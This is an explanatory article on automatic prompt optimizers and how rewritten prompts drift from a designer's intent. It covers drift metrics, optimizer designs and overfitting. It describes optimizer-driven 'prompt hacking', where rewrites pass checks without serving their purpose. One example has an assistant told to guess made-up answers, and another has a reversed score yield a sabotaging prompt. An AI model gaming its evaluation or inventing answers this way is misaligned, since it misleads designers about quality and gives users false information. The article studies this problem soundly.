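# Drift from original intent when AI systems automatically rewrite their own instructions

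## What it means for a rewritten instruction to keep its intent

A language model is a program that continues the text it receives, and the text a person gives it is the prompt. Companies that build products on language models usually write one standing prompt, the system prompt, which their software places before every user's message. It sets out the task, the tone, what to refuse and the format of the answer. People used to write and revise prompts by hand, mostly by trial and error, but software now does much of the revising. Prompt optimizers are programs that try new wordings and keep the ones that score higher. Some models criticize their own output and revise it. Agents, which are language models that act through tools over many steps, edit the memory and personality files they read each time they start.

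In all of these cases, the system ends up with different instructions from the ones its designer wrote. It may still do what the designer wanted, and when it doesn't, the failure is usually called drift. Researchers also use the word for changes in wording, changes in scores and even changes of mind, so it helps to define the term before looking at any results.

### How a prompt gets rewritten

Suppose a company that sells dishwashers sets up a support assistant. Its designer writes a three-sentence prompt, called the seed prompt, that tells the assistant to answer the customer's question from the manual, cite the page, and say so if the manual does not cover the question. She wants to improve the prompt automatically, so she collects a few hundred past questions with their correct answers and picks a metric, the number that the rewriting should raise. Her metric is the share of questions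 that the assistant answers correctly. Citing the page does not raise this number, and neither does admitting that the manual has no answer.

The rewriting then runs as a loop. Ramnath, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Automatic Prompt Optimization Techniques*, found the same skeleton under dozens of methods, and for the support assistant it looks like this:

1. The task model, which is the language model that talks to customers, answers a batch of questions under the current prompt.
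2. A program marks the answers against the key.
3. A second language model, the optimizer model, receives the prompt together with some of the failures and proposes new wordings.
4. The task model answers questions under each new wording, and the program keeps the wording with the highest score.

After a few rounds, the loop stops and returns its best prompt. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a typical small run, with three rounds and between 100 and 300 examples split equally into a training set and a validation set. The optimizer model learned from failures on the training set, and the winning prompt was chosen by its score on the validation set. A separate test set stayed out of the loop until the end, because a prompt's score on the questions that shaped it is a poor guide to how it will perform on new ones.

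Ramnath and colleagues write the goal as a formula. With p for a prompt, x for a question, M for the task model and f for the metric, the loop looks for

p* = the prompt p that maximizes the average of f(M(p, x)) over the validation questions x.

No program can try every possible sequence of words, so real optimizers only approximate p*. The designer's wishes enter the formula only through f. The search begins at the seed prompt, but nothing in the formula rewards staying close to it.

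For the dishwasher questions, f can simply compare outputs with an answer key. Many tasks have no key because the designer cares about a quality such as conciseness, so developers often use a judge model, which is a language model that grades the outputs. The judge model has its own prompt, and small changes in that prompt's wording can shift its grades too.

### Intent as a set of requirements

What the designer wanted is easier to work with as a set of separate requirements for the output. She may or may not have written a given requirement down, and it may or may not count toward the metric. For the support assistant, the four combinations might look like this.

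| | Counts toward the score | Does not count toward the score |
|---|---|---|
| In the seed prompt | The answer is correct | The answer comes from the manual; it cites the page; the assistant admits when the manual has no answer |
| Not in the seed prompt | Part names match the spelling in the answer key | No advice to open the casing of a machine that is plugged in; a reply in the customer's own language |

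The right-hand column holds the unscored requirements. This arrangement is realistic. In *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, Han and Kim (2026) gave their task model a seed prompt with almost the same contents: reply in a fixed data format, cite the paragraphs that support the answer, return the word "UNANSWERABLE" when the context is insufficient, and stay within 20 words. Their metric counted only exact matches with the right answer.

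Nobody can check the requirements in the bottom row, because nobody has listed them. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, studied such gaps using 60 plausible requirements for three tasks. For example, a developer might give a travel adviser a friendly tone and forbid it to handle bookings, but never mention that it should remind people about visas. In 41.1% of cases, the models of the time met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. That share was 70.7% for format requirements and 22.9% for requirements that apply only in certain situations, such as the visa reminder.

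Their more worrying finding is that how well a model met a requirement varied more than twice as much across prompts when the requirement was unstated as when it was stated. So whether a model meets an unstated requirement can depend on wording that seems unrelated to it, and a rewrite can make the model miss the requirement without deleting anything. Stating every requirement only partly solves this. Yang and colleagues found that models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one listed, but GPT-4o, a 2024 model, managed 85.0% when the prompt listed 19. Newer models can probably handle longer lists, but a designer still has to think of the requirements to include.

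### What counts as drift

Drift is a change in behaviour that results from the system rewriting its own instruction and that the designer would reject if shown it.

The word "behaviour" excludes edits that change the text but not what the system does. Some researchers instead measure drift in the text itself. *POaaS* (2026), a method for cleaning up prompts for small models, defines drift as one minus the lexical similarity of the old and new prompts, and accepts an edit only if drift stays under a limit. This measure is easy to compute and sensible as a precaution, but it fails as a definition because good edits also change the text. *BT-APE* (2026), which optimized prompts for classifying software requirements, found that larger shifts in meaning between successive prompts tended to go with higher scores.

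The words "would reject" exclude two kinds of welcome change from drift, improvements and corrections. It is an improvement if the assistant answers more questions correctly and still cites its pages. It is a correction if the manual moves online and loses its page numbers, and a rewrite has the assistant cite section headings instead. This contradicts the wording of the seed prompt, but the designer would say she should have written it that way herself, so faithfulness to the seed text is the wrong standard.

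The phrase "caused by the system's own rewriting" excludes two other sources of trouble. The first is sabotage. An outsider might slip a sentence into the assistant's files that steers customers toward a rival brand. The designer would certainly reject the result, but it serves someone else's purpose, and the remedy is to control who can write to the files. Drift can happen without ill will, when the rewriting loop does what its metric rewards. The second source is a change in the task model. Vendors replace models, sometimes without announcing it, and behaviour shifts even though the prompt is unchanged. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-4o became 48% less likely to produce skimmable text between its May and August 2024 versions. Unstated requirements again suffered more, and were almost twice as likely as stated ones to fall by over 20%. To tell drift from a model change, one can run the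 seed prompt and the rewritten prompt on the same model version and compare the outputs.

### Five edits

A definition is only as good as its verdicts, and some edits are harder to judge than others.

In the support assistant example, the optimizer model receives a batch of failures in which the assistant declined to answer, and it replaces the designer's third sentence with an instruction always to give the most likely answer. Her metric gives no points for a refusal and deducts none for a wrong guess, so guessing can only help. In this simplest form of drift, the score rises, but customers now get made-up answers when the manual does not cover their question.

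The second edit is a real example from *PrefPO*, in which Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026) report that TextGrad, a widely used optimizer, changed a demand for "at least 50" sentences to "exactly 65". Every text of 65 sentences has at least 50, so a text that follows the new prompt also passes a program that checks the original demand. Aiming well above the minimum presumably protects against a model that miscounts. Whether the edit is drift depends on why the designer set a minimum. If she only needed the text to reach a threshold, she has lost nothing. If she wanted a substantial piece that could run as long as its subject needed, the new prompt removes that freedom, and she would reject it. In ordinary use, "at least" sets a minimum and also permits more, so it seems better to treat the edit as drift by default. Singhal and colleagues class it as prompt hacking, in which an optimizer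 rewrites a prompt to pass the evaluation criteria without properly serving them.

A third case, also from Singhal and colleagues, is clearer. The task was to write a poem about two people who meet in a coffee shop, with a fixed closing line. TextGrad's prompt grew to 4,002 characters. To protect the closing line, it banned quotation marks, apostrophes, contractions, possessives and accented letters from the entire poem, so even "café" had to lose its accent. The prompt passed its check every time, but a person who had asked for a poem would be unlikely to accept those restrictions.

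A rewrite can change most of a prompt's wording without changing its intent. *Learning from Prompt itself* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) includes successive versions of a prompt for multiple-choice questions about dates. Between the fourth version and the seventh, almost every phrase changed: "carefully analyze" became "accurately interpret", "verify" became "validate", and precise matching became "exact alignment". The model still had to read the date, apply the adjustment step by step, check the result and choose the matching option. The score rose from 96.0 to 99.2, and a designer would probably not object to any of the changes.

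The fifth example is the reverse, a small change in wording that did harm. In April 2026 Anthropic added two short sentences to the long system prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent, limiting the text between actions to 25 words and most final replies to 100. People made this edit, so it is not drift in the strict sense. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how, after users complained, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop, and they withdrew the sentences four days after release. A limit on the amount of changed wording would probably have blocked the date prompt but allowed this edit.

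### Counting the changes

The natural way to look for drift is to run both prompts on the same test items and compare them item by item, one requirement at a time. Han and Kim supply the vocabulary. A new violation is an item that met the requirement under the seed prompt and fails it under the rewritten one. A repair is the reverse. With n test items,

net regression = (new violations − repairs) / n.

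A positive figure means the rewrite made results on that requirement worse overall. The following invented count for the support assistant covers 100 test questions and the requirement that the answer cite the right page.

| | Cites the right page after the rewrite | Fails after the rewrite | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited the right page before | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| Failed before | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 73 | 27 | 100 |

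There are 12 new violations and 5 repairs, so net regression is (12 − 5) / 100, or 7%. In total, 17 items changed.

A small change in overall accuracy can hide many changes in individual answers. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) ran an optimizer on a legal task whose seed prompt had one line of task instructions, which was to decide whether a statement is hearsay. The optimizer expanded that line into a step-by-step procedure. Correct answers on the test set rose from 35 to 36 out of 49, because seven answers became right and six became wrong. This matters when some errors are worse than others, which may not be the case for a quiz. But if a support desk used to give safe advice about leaks and now gives safe advice about filters instead, it has a problem that the average will not reveal.

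Some of these flips have nothing to do with the prompt. Language models can answer the same question differently on two occasions, even at the setting meant to minimize randomness, and Mitra and Mahmud warn that part of the movement they counted may come from this. Running the seed prompt twice and taking the same counts between the two runs gives the noise floor. If two runs of the dishwasher prompt differ by two new violations, the 12 after the rewrite are well above the noise floor, but three would have been too few to support a conclusion. Han and Kim measured a noise floor of at most 0.7% new violations on every requirement they tested. Their rule rejected any prompt with a net regression above zero, and even this small amount of noise made the seed prompt fail by one or two items in three runs where it was entered as a candidate against itself.

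Chen and colleagues use a different measure in their optimizer, HAPO. They take the items that the previous version of the prompt solved and ask what share the new version still solves:

retention = items solved before and still solved / items solved before.

HAPO defines "prompt drift" as one minus retention, and stops optimizing when drift passes 10%. This meaning is common in the field. *From Monolithic to Modular* (2026) likewise uses "prompt drifting" for edits that fix some cases and break others. For page citations in the table above, retention is 68 / 80, or 85%, so drift in HAPO's sense is 15%. Retention ignores repairs, so it is a stricter test than net regression of whether a rewrite preserves what the designer already had.

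HAPO's retention check counts only items that the metric scores, so an assistant that stopped citing pages would show perfect retention as long as its answers stayed correct. The check also compares each version only with the one just before it. A loop that loses 5% of its solved items at every step therefore never exceeds the 10% limit, but after ten steps, if none of the lost items are recovered, it has kept only about 60% of the items the seed prompt solved. Comparing each version with the seed prompt as well would reveal this loss. Chen and colleagues report accuracy for their finished prompts but no retention figures, so how often rewrites exceeded the limit is unknown.

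All of these measures cover only requirements that somebody has listed and found a way to check. If an instruction to write at least 50 sentences is rewritten to require exactly 65, the change produces no new violations of the original requirement. The loss shows up only if the designer adds a requirement that length should vary with the subject, and she may not realize she wants this until she has read a dozen essays of identical length.

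### When the designer changes her mind

If people discover what they want by looking at outputs, there may be no fixed intent for a rewritten prompt to keep.

The best-known evidence comes from *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024), a study of nine experienced developers building automatic checks for a prompt that extracted the names of people, companies and other entities from tweets. The developers graded outputs as good or bad while a tool proposed criteria and matching checks. Five of the nine changed their criteria as they graded, adding new ones when they saw a new kind of bad output and reinterpreting old ones. Two developers at first failed any output that contained an entity that was not a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. Another was unsure whether a brand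 name taken from a hashtag should count, and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. They doubt that more time would have eliminated it, because the developers were adapting their criteria to the particular outputs they saw.

A study of nine people working for up to 40 minutes each cannot show how far criteria shift over months of real use. But its basic observation, that people revise their criteria as they see outputs, is hard to dismiss, and it is a particular problem for the optimization loop. The loop fixes its metric at the start and then generates outputs the designer has never seen, which are the kind that would have led her to revise the metric.

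The definition of drift survives this with some adjustments. It depends on what the designer would reject if shown the change, not on a list drawn up in advance, so a requirement she discovers late still counts. But a finding of drift holds only relative to her criteria on a given date. When those criteria change, the fair procedure is to apply the new ones to the outputs of both the seed prompt and the rewritten prompt. If the developers in the study had compared two prompts, relaxing "all" to "most" would have let more outputs from each prompt pass, but the difference between the prompts would still have been meaningful. Comparing new grades for the rewritten prompt with old grades for the seed prompt would have shown very little.

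A harder problem is that a designer's criteria can shift to match whatever the system produces. A designer who reads only the rewritten assistant's answers may gradually come to accept missing page numbers as normal, and under the definition their absence would then no longer count as drift. Showing her old and new answers side by side, without saying which is which, partly guards against this. Some requirements are also less likely to shift than others. One of Shankar's developers distinguished criteria that could tolerate some failures from those that "must absolutely pass". A friendly tone probably belongs in the first group, but the dishwasher company is unlikely to start accepting invented answers that are not in the manual.

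## How the main prompt optimizers work

The program that rewrites an assistant's prompt partly determines whether the assistant starts to invent answers. The main prompt optimizers all run the same basic loop, but they differ in what the optimizer model reads, which parts of the prompt it may change, and how the program chooses among candidate prompts. These differences affect how much of the designer's intent can reach the finished prompt.

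### The problem in formal terms

The prompt p* defined earlier has the highest average score on the validation questions, but the designer of the dishwasher assistant wants a prompt that also works on the questions customers will ask next year. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines the best instruction as the one with the highest expected score over all the questions it might face. Most of those questions haven't been asked yet, so the average score on a sample serves as an estimate. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) also limits the search to at most B runs, where in each run the task model answers one question and the metric scores the answer. Testing 100 wordings on 300 questions takes 30,000 runs, so much of the design of these methods is aimed at using fewer.

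Neural networks learn using gradients, which measure how a small change to each internal setting would change the network's error. Prompts have no equivalent, because words can't be changed in small increments and developers often can access a model only through a vendor's interface, which hides its internals. Prompt optimizers instead rely on a language model's guesses.

### APE: guessing the instruction from examples

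The oldest of these methods, APE (Automatic Prompt Engineer), can work without a seed prompt. Its optimizer model is given a few inputs with their correct outputs, such as "cold" with "hot" and "tall" with "short", and proposes an instruction that might connect them. The program collects many of these instructions and tests them all on a small random part of the training data. It drops the low scorers, tests the rest on a fresh part, and repeats this until only a few remain. It then runs those on the full training set and selects the one with the highest score. The optimizer model can also write variants of the remaining instructions with similar meanings, but this helped so little that Zhou and colleagues left it out by default.

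In 2022, APE's method was enough to match human prompt engineers. On 24 simple language tasks with InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, its instructions scored an interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the results) of 0.810, compared with 0.749 for the engineers' instructions.

By default, APE's optimizer model learns about the task only from the example pairs. If the dishwasher company's answer key lists answers without page numbers, nothing in the pairs would lead the model to mention pages in its guesses. The method also allows a human-written starting point, which Zhou and colleagues used in their experiments on truthfulness.

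### OPRO: learning from past scores

APE's basic search never shows the optimizer model how its prompts scored. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced OPRO (Optimization by PROmpting), which uses those scores as the main source of information. At each step, OPRO sends the optimizer model a request containing the 20 best prompts so far with their scores, ordered from worst to best. The request also includes three training questions with their answers, and an instruction to write a new prompt that differs from the old ones and scores as high as possible. The model answers this request eight times per step. OPRO then scores the new prompts on a sample of training questions, adds them to the record and repeats, by default for 200 steps.

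The optimizer model may write anything it likes, but in the default setup it does not learn which questions a prompt got wrong. It has to work out from the scores alone what makes a wording good, and scores can respond to wording in odd ways. Yang, Wang and colleagues tested PaLM 2-L, a Google model of the time, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems:

| Opening of the model's answer | Correct answers |
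|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step." | 71.8% |
| "Let's solve the problem together." | 60.5% |
| "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step." | 49.4% |
| "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." | 80.2% |

The third sentence combines the first two and scores lower than either. OPRO found the fourth at step 107. These results are old and come from an old model, so they provide little evidence of how sensitive current models are. They do show why an optimizer may rewrite a sentence whose meaning was fine, since the scores differ even though a designer would see almost no difference in intent among the four.

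OPRO keeps the seed prompt in the same list as the prompts it generates. The list holds the 20 highest-scoring prompts, and each step generates eight new ones, so a low-scoring seed can drop out after three steps. From then on, the optimizer model's input no longer includes the designer's original prompt.

### ProTeGi and TextGrad: criticism in place of a gradient

A few months before OPRO, Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, had already shown the optimizer model the task model's mistakes. One step of their method, ProTeGi, goes as follows:

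1. The task model answers 64 training items under the current prompt, and the program collects the errors.
2. The optimizer model reads the prompt along with four of the errors and writes four criticisms of the prompt. It does the same for the other groups of errors.
3. The optimizer model edits the prompt once for each criticism, to fix the fault it describes.
4. The optimizer model paraphrases each edited prompt twice, to try nearby wordings.
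5. The program picks eight of the resulting prompts at random for each parent prompt, tests them, and carries the best four overall into the next step.

The criticism serves as a gradient because it indicates a direction in which to change the prompt. Keeping four prompts at each step instead of one, a technique called beam search, protects against committing too early to a wording that doesn't lead to better prompts.

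To save runs in step 5, the program borrows a method from the mathematics of slot machines. Each candidate prompt is a machine with an unknown payout, and testing it on a random item is one pull of the lever. In one variant, the program next tests the prompt with the largest value of

Q(p) + c √(log t / N(p)),

where Q(p) is the prompt's average score so far, N(p) is the number of items it has already faced, t counts the rounds and c is a constant. The second term is large for prompts with few tests, so the program gives each candidate a fair trial before spending most of its runs on the promising ones.

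In 2023, ProTeGi improved on its starting prompts by an average of 15.3% across four classification tasks. Pryzant and colleagues describe the typical change as turning a vague task description into more precise instructions. This is useful when the examples reflect what the designer meant, but the optimizer model also fills in details she never specified. ProTeGi doesn't limit how much of the prompt the optimizer model can change in one edit, whereas an engineer sets the step size in ordinary gradient descent.

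*TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to systems with several components. It works backwards from the final evaluation. A model first explains how the answer could have been better, then uses this criticism to explain how the prompt that produced the answer could have been better. If an earlier component's output fed into the prompt, the criticism passes on to that component too. The optimizer model then rewrites the prompt to address the collected criticisms. The designer can add constraints in plain language, such as a format for the last line, though models follow them less reliably when there are many. Yuksekgonul and colleagues call the criticisms "gradients" as a metaphor. They don't guarantee that a rewrite will help, so the program checks each new prompt on a validation set and keeps it only if the score improves.

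Their prompt experiments used GPT-4o to improve prompts for the weaker GPT-3.5, with 12 rounds of three training examples each. On an object-counting task, accuracy rose from 77.8% to 91.9%. The seed prompt told the model to put its answer, in a fixed format, on the last line. The optimized prompt kept the format but no longer mentioned the last line. This omission didn't lower the score because the metric checked only the final number, but it might have broken software that reads the last line of every response.

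### DSPy and MIPROv2: programs with several prompts

Many products use a chain of prompts. The dishwasher assistant might use one prompt to write a search query for the manual and another to answer from the pages it finds. *DSPy* (Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues, 2023) introduced a programming framework for such chains. A designer names each stage's inputs and outputs, for example "question -> answer", and DSPy generates a basic prompt from those names. An optimizer then takes the program, some training inputs and a metric, and returns the program with better prompts. The designer may therefore write only a few words of the seed prompt.

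The early version of DSPy mainly tunes demonstrations, which are worked examples inside the prompt for the task model to imitate. It produces them by running the program on training inputs and keeping the runs whose final output scores well. From each of these runs, it takes the input and output of every stage as a demonstration for that stage. Nobody has to label the intermediate steps, but the method treats every step as good whenever the final score is good. If the dishwasher assistant gives the right answer but cites the wrong page, the run still passes, and the prompt may include the wrong citation as an example to imitate.

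MIPRO, introduced in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024), also tunes the instructions. It first collects several sets of demonstrations for each stage. The optimizer model then uses summaries of the data and program, along with some successful runs, to write several candidate instructions for each stage. MIPRO must then find the best combination of instructions and demonstrations, but there are too many to test them all. MIPROv2, the version in use today, proposes 18 instructions and 18 sets of demonstrations at its heaviest setting. If each stage has that many to choose from, a one-stage program has 324 combinations and a two-stage program has 104,976.

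MIPRO searches the possible combinations with a surrogate model, a statistical model that takes little compute and uses the results so far to predict how well untested combinations would score. MIPRO tests a promising combination on a small batch, updates the surrogate and picks the next one. Periodically, it takes the combination with the best average score so far and tests it on the full training set. At the end, it returns the combination that scored best on the full set. In 2024 tests by Opsahl-Ong and colleagues, MIPRO beat the other optimizers they tried on five of seven programs, by up to 13 percentage points.

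The surrogate selects among candidate instructions but does not write them, so low scores do not lead to better proposals. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues regard this as a shortcoming, but it is an advantage for designers worried about drift, because the optimizer model writes every candidate from the original program and never from another rewrite.

### GEPA: reflection on transcripts

GEPA (Genetic-Pareto) gives the optimizer model more information than the other main optimizers do. Agrawal and colleagues argue that a single score discards most of the useful information in a run. If a program fails to compile, for example, the error message is more useful than a score of zero. GEPA therefore passes on the whole transcript of a run, including the task model's reasoning and tool use, along with any written feedback from the metric.

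GEPA sets aside part of the data for feedback and another part for validation. It begins with a pool that contains only the seed prompt, and repeats these steps until the budget runs out:

1. The program picks a parent prompt from the pool.
2. The task model runs under the parent prompt on a small batch from the feedback data. Agrawal and colleagues used batches of three.
3. The optimizer model reads the parent prompt, the transcripts, the scores and the feedback, and writes a new prompt.
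4. The task model runs on the same batch under the new prompt.
5. If the score has improved, the program tests the new prompt on all the validation items and adds it to the pool. Otherwise it discards it.

When a system has several prompts, GEPA changes one at a time. *PID-Gated Continual Prompt Adaptation Under Noisy Feedback*, a 2026 paper that uses the current software, notes that a tie does not count as an improvement in step 5.

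In step 3, GEPA sends the optimizer model a fixed request to infer a detailed description of the task from the examples, and to write down any specialized facts it finds there, because the task model may not have them later. The optimizer model therefore infers what the designer wants from the examples. In one of Agrawal and colleagues' experiments, the seed prompt for the second search in a question-answering system was only "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." GEPA turned this into more than a page of advice, with headings, a procedure and a sample query about the population of Madeira. Almost none of it came from the seed prompt. The advice is sensible for the task, but a designer would have to read it closely to know whether she agreed with all of it.

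### One round of GEPA

The "Pareto" in the name refers to how step 1 chooses a parent. Suppose the pool for the dishwasher assistant contains three prompts. A is the seed prompt, B tells the assistant to identify the customer's model before it answers, and C tells it to start from the table of error codes. The program has tested each prompt on four validation questions, scoring 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

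| Prompt | Cleaning the filter | Salt for model 300 | Eco cycle on model 500 | Meaning of error E4 | Average | Can it be a parent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (seed) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | No, B dominates it |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | Yes, with probability 3/4 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | Yes, with probability 1/4 |

The program first finds the prompts that have or share the top score on at least one question. A and B tie for the top score on the filter question, B alone has it on the next two, and C alone has it on the error code, so all three pass.

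It then removes any prompt that another dominates, meaning that the other does at least as well on every question and better on at least one. B matches A on the filter and the error code and beats it on the two questions about specific models, so A is removed. C has the same average as A, but it stays because no other prompt gets the error code right, so none dominates it.

Finally, the program picks a parent at random from the survivors. Each survivor's chance is proportional to the number of questions on which it has the top score. B has three and C has one, which gives the probabilities in the table.

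Suppose C is drawn as the parent. The task model answers three questions from the feedback data using C and gets one right. The optimizer model reads the transcripts, notes that the assistant consulted the error table even when a customer asked about detergent, and writes prompt D, which reserves the table for questions about faults. With D, the task model gets two of the three right, so D goes on to the validation questions, where the model answers the salt and error-code questions correctly and the other two wrongly. D now dominates C. In the next round, B has the top score on three questions and D on two, so B becomes the parent with probability 3/5 and D with 2/5.

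If the budget ended here, GEPA would return B, because the final choice depends only on the average score. C and D would have served only as intermediate candidates, and the assistant would still have no definition of E4. Page citations did not affect any of these choices.

Keeping specialists like C seems to improve results. With Qwen3 8B, a small open model, Agrawal and colleagues compared ways of choosing the parent on four tasks while leaving the rest of GEPA unchanged. The Pareto method raised the mean score by 12.4 points over the unoptimized system, compared with 6.1 for always picking the prompt with the best average and 5.1 for a beam of four prompts. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) reconstructs an example, the family tree of a prompt for maths problems, in which GEPA kept one prompt available as a parent despite its lower overall score.

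### Current use and performance

GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad are all still in use, and GEPA is now probably the most prominent. *Prompt Optimization*, a guide from the widely used open-source machine learning platform MLflow, lists GEPA, MIPROv2 and SIMBA among the leading optimizers. According to DSPy's documentation, SIMBA looks for examples on which the outputs vary a lot, then writes rules or adds demonstrations in response. Databricks customers can use GEPA through *MLflow Prompt Optimization (beta)*, and Comet's *Optimization algorithms overview* includes it alongside Comet's own methods. According to its own project page, GEPA has more than 50 production uses, including at Shopify, Dropbox and OpenAI. GEPA can now optimize any text that a program can score, and coding agents such as Claude Code can run it themselves.

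Researchers use these same programs as baselines for new methods. *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) compares its method with MIPROv2 and GEPA, and *RLPE* (2026) compares its method with GEPA and TextGrad. Both papers use GPT-5.6 Sol as the optimizer model.

How much better GEPA performs than its rivals is less certain. Agrawal and colleagues report these average scores over six tasks, including maths, question answering and following precise instructions:

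| | Qwen3 8B | GPT-4.1 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Unoptimized | 45.2 | 53.0 |
| MIPROv2 | 47.8 | 58.7 |
| TextGrad | not tested | 59.1 |
| GEPA | 54.9 | 65.2 |

GEPA's lead over MIPROv2 is about 7 points on average, although the figure in the GEPA paper's abstract is more than 10%. GEPA had no lead in the comparison by Singhal and colleagues, where the averages over nine tasks were 0.875 for their own optimizer, PrefPO, 0.873 for MIPROv2, 0.870 for GEPA and 0.850 for TextGrad. In each paper, the new method ranks first, and the differences in the second paper are too small to mean much. The choice of tasks probably matters more than the choice among the leading optimizers.

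The more recent *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* used GEPA to raise a DeepSeek model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 85.2% to 90.8%. Prompt engineering by hand gained only 2 points, which could have been chance. GEPA was run only once, so another run might turn out differently. Among other things, GEPA's prompt added the answer key's conventions, such as exact values instead of decimals, which turned near misses into exact matches. A designer who needs answers in that form would welcome the change, but for one who wants a model that is better at mathematics, the 5.6-point gain overstates the improvement.

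Optimization can also make a system worse. With Qwen3 8B, MIPROv2 lowered the score on a set of competition maths problems from 27.3 to 20.0. GEPA's optional merge step, which combines prompts from separate branches of the family tree, lowered the score on following precise instructions from 36.9 to 28.2. *MAS-PromptBench* (2026), which tests optimizers on teams of agents, therefore keeps the seed prompts unless the new ones beat them on validation data. This rule is sensible, but with 25 validation items a single answer can determine which prompts are kept.

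### Where the designer's intent enters

In the standard setup, the designer's intent can shape the finished prompt only through the seed prompt, the examples, the feedback text and the metric. Some of these influence it much more than others.

The seed prompt has less influence than one might expect. APE can work without one, and OPRO can stop showing it to the optimizer model. ProTeGi and GEPA show the optimizer model the prompt it is about to edit, which is no longer the seed after the first successful rewrite. If a rewrite of the dishwasher prompt drops the sentence about citing pages, the optimizer model that edits this version next has no information about that sentence unless the examples or the feedback reveal it. TextGrad can optionally show earlier versions.

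An optimizer model can learn a requirement from examples only if the examples show it. If the answer key includes page numbers, for instance, the model can infer that they matter, even if the metric ignores them.

Feedback text is the most flexible of the four, because the designer can write whatever she would tell a colleague. According to DSPy's documentation, a GEPA metric can return a written comment with each score, so hers could return "correct, but cites no page". Many developers will not write such comments, and the optimizer model will then get only a stock sentence stating the score. Even a good comment affects only which prompts the optimizer model proposes. A rewrite that gets one more answer right enters the pool even if it doesn't address the comment, while one that restores the page numbers but gets the same number of answers right is rejected.

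The metric alone decides which prompts the optimizer keeps. Agrawal and colleagues showed how completely the search follows it by reversing the score, so that GEPA looked for prompts that made GPT-5 Mini fail at competition maths. The seed prompt, examples and method were otherwise of the usual kind. Each prompt had to keep all the information needed for the task and not contradict it. GEPA found one that added remarks about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to the ordinary instructions, and accuracy fell from 76% to 10%.

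DSPy's optimization guide advises developers who dislike something about the finished program to check whether they defined the task well and whether the metric needs updating. This is good advice, but it helps only developers who have noticed a problem.

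## Overfitting to the examples used to choose a prompt

Optimizers choose the prompt that scores highest on some set of examples. That prompt usually overfits the set, meaning it does better on those examples than it would on new ones of the same kind. Overfitting is easy to miss because it raises the score, and it can happen even when the metric is exactly right. If the dishwasher company cares only about correct answers, a prompt that answers 90% of 100 validation questions correctly may get only 82% of next year's questions right. More validation questions would correct this error, but they would not stop a flawed metric from favouring the wrong prompt.

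### How choosing the best score rewards luck

Suppose an optimizer writes 20 prompts for the dishwasher assistant, all with a true accuracy of 80%, and tests each on 100 questions. Chance alone gives the scores a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 points. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the best observed score averages about 80 + 1.87 × 4 = 87.5%. The designer sees a gain of 7.5 points that doesn't exist, an error statisticians call the winner's curse.

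The table gives the average excess, in points, for other numbers of prompts and questions.

| Prompts compared | 100 questions | 400 questions | 1,600 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.1 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 7.5 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 |

These figures assume independent scores, but in practice all the prompts are tested on the same questions. If the questions happen to be easy, all 20 scores rise together, and this shared luck can't help one prompt beat another. If shared luck makes up half the variance, the excess in the example falls from 7.5 points to 5.3. Half is realistic, since *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) found that 44% to 60% of the error variance in measured gains was specific to each candidate prompt.

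Real prompts also differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. If true accuracies have a standard deviation of s and the luck specific to each prompt has a standard deviation of e, the genuine share of the lead is

h² = s² / (s² + e²).

Animal breeders use the same formula to predict how much of a selected parent's advantage its offspring will inherit. With s and e both at 4 points, the best of 20 prompts scores on average 10.6 points above the mean, and half of that lead is luck. The highest scorer is still the best choice, but its score is a poor estimate of its accuracy. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which studies randomized experiments, likewise found that this bias is largest when samples are small and the options are nearly tied, and that it is small when one option is clearly better.

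Selection does more harm when most rewrites make the prompt worse. Hu and Tang let Qwen models rewrite their own instructions and checked every candidate on 600 held-out questions. The first rewrite of a one-sentence seed prompt often helped, but after that only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the prompt they replaced. If a rewrite is truly 4 points worse than the current prompt, and the measured difference has a standard error of 4 points, the rewrite will look better about 16% of the time, by 2 points on average. A loop that keeps every apparent improvement will accept the worse prompt whenever that happens.

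### Measured gaps

In the 2023 OPRO paper, Yang and colleagues reported training accuracies that were often 5% to 20% higher than test accuracies, yet by default they set aside no validation set. They argued that overfitting does less harm when all candidate prompts overfit to a similar extent, because the highest training score then still identifies a good prompt. In two experiments with a validation set, validation scores rose and fell along with training scores.

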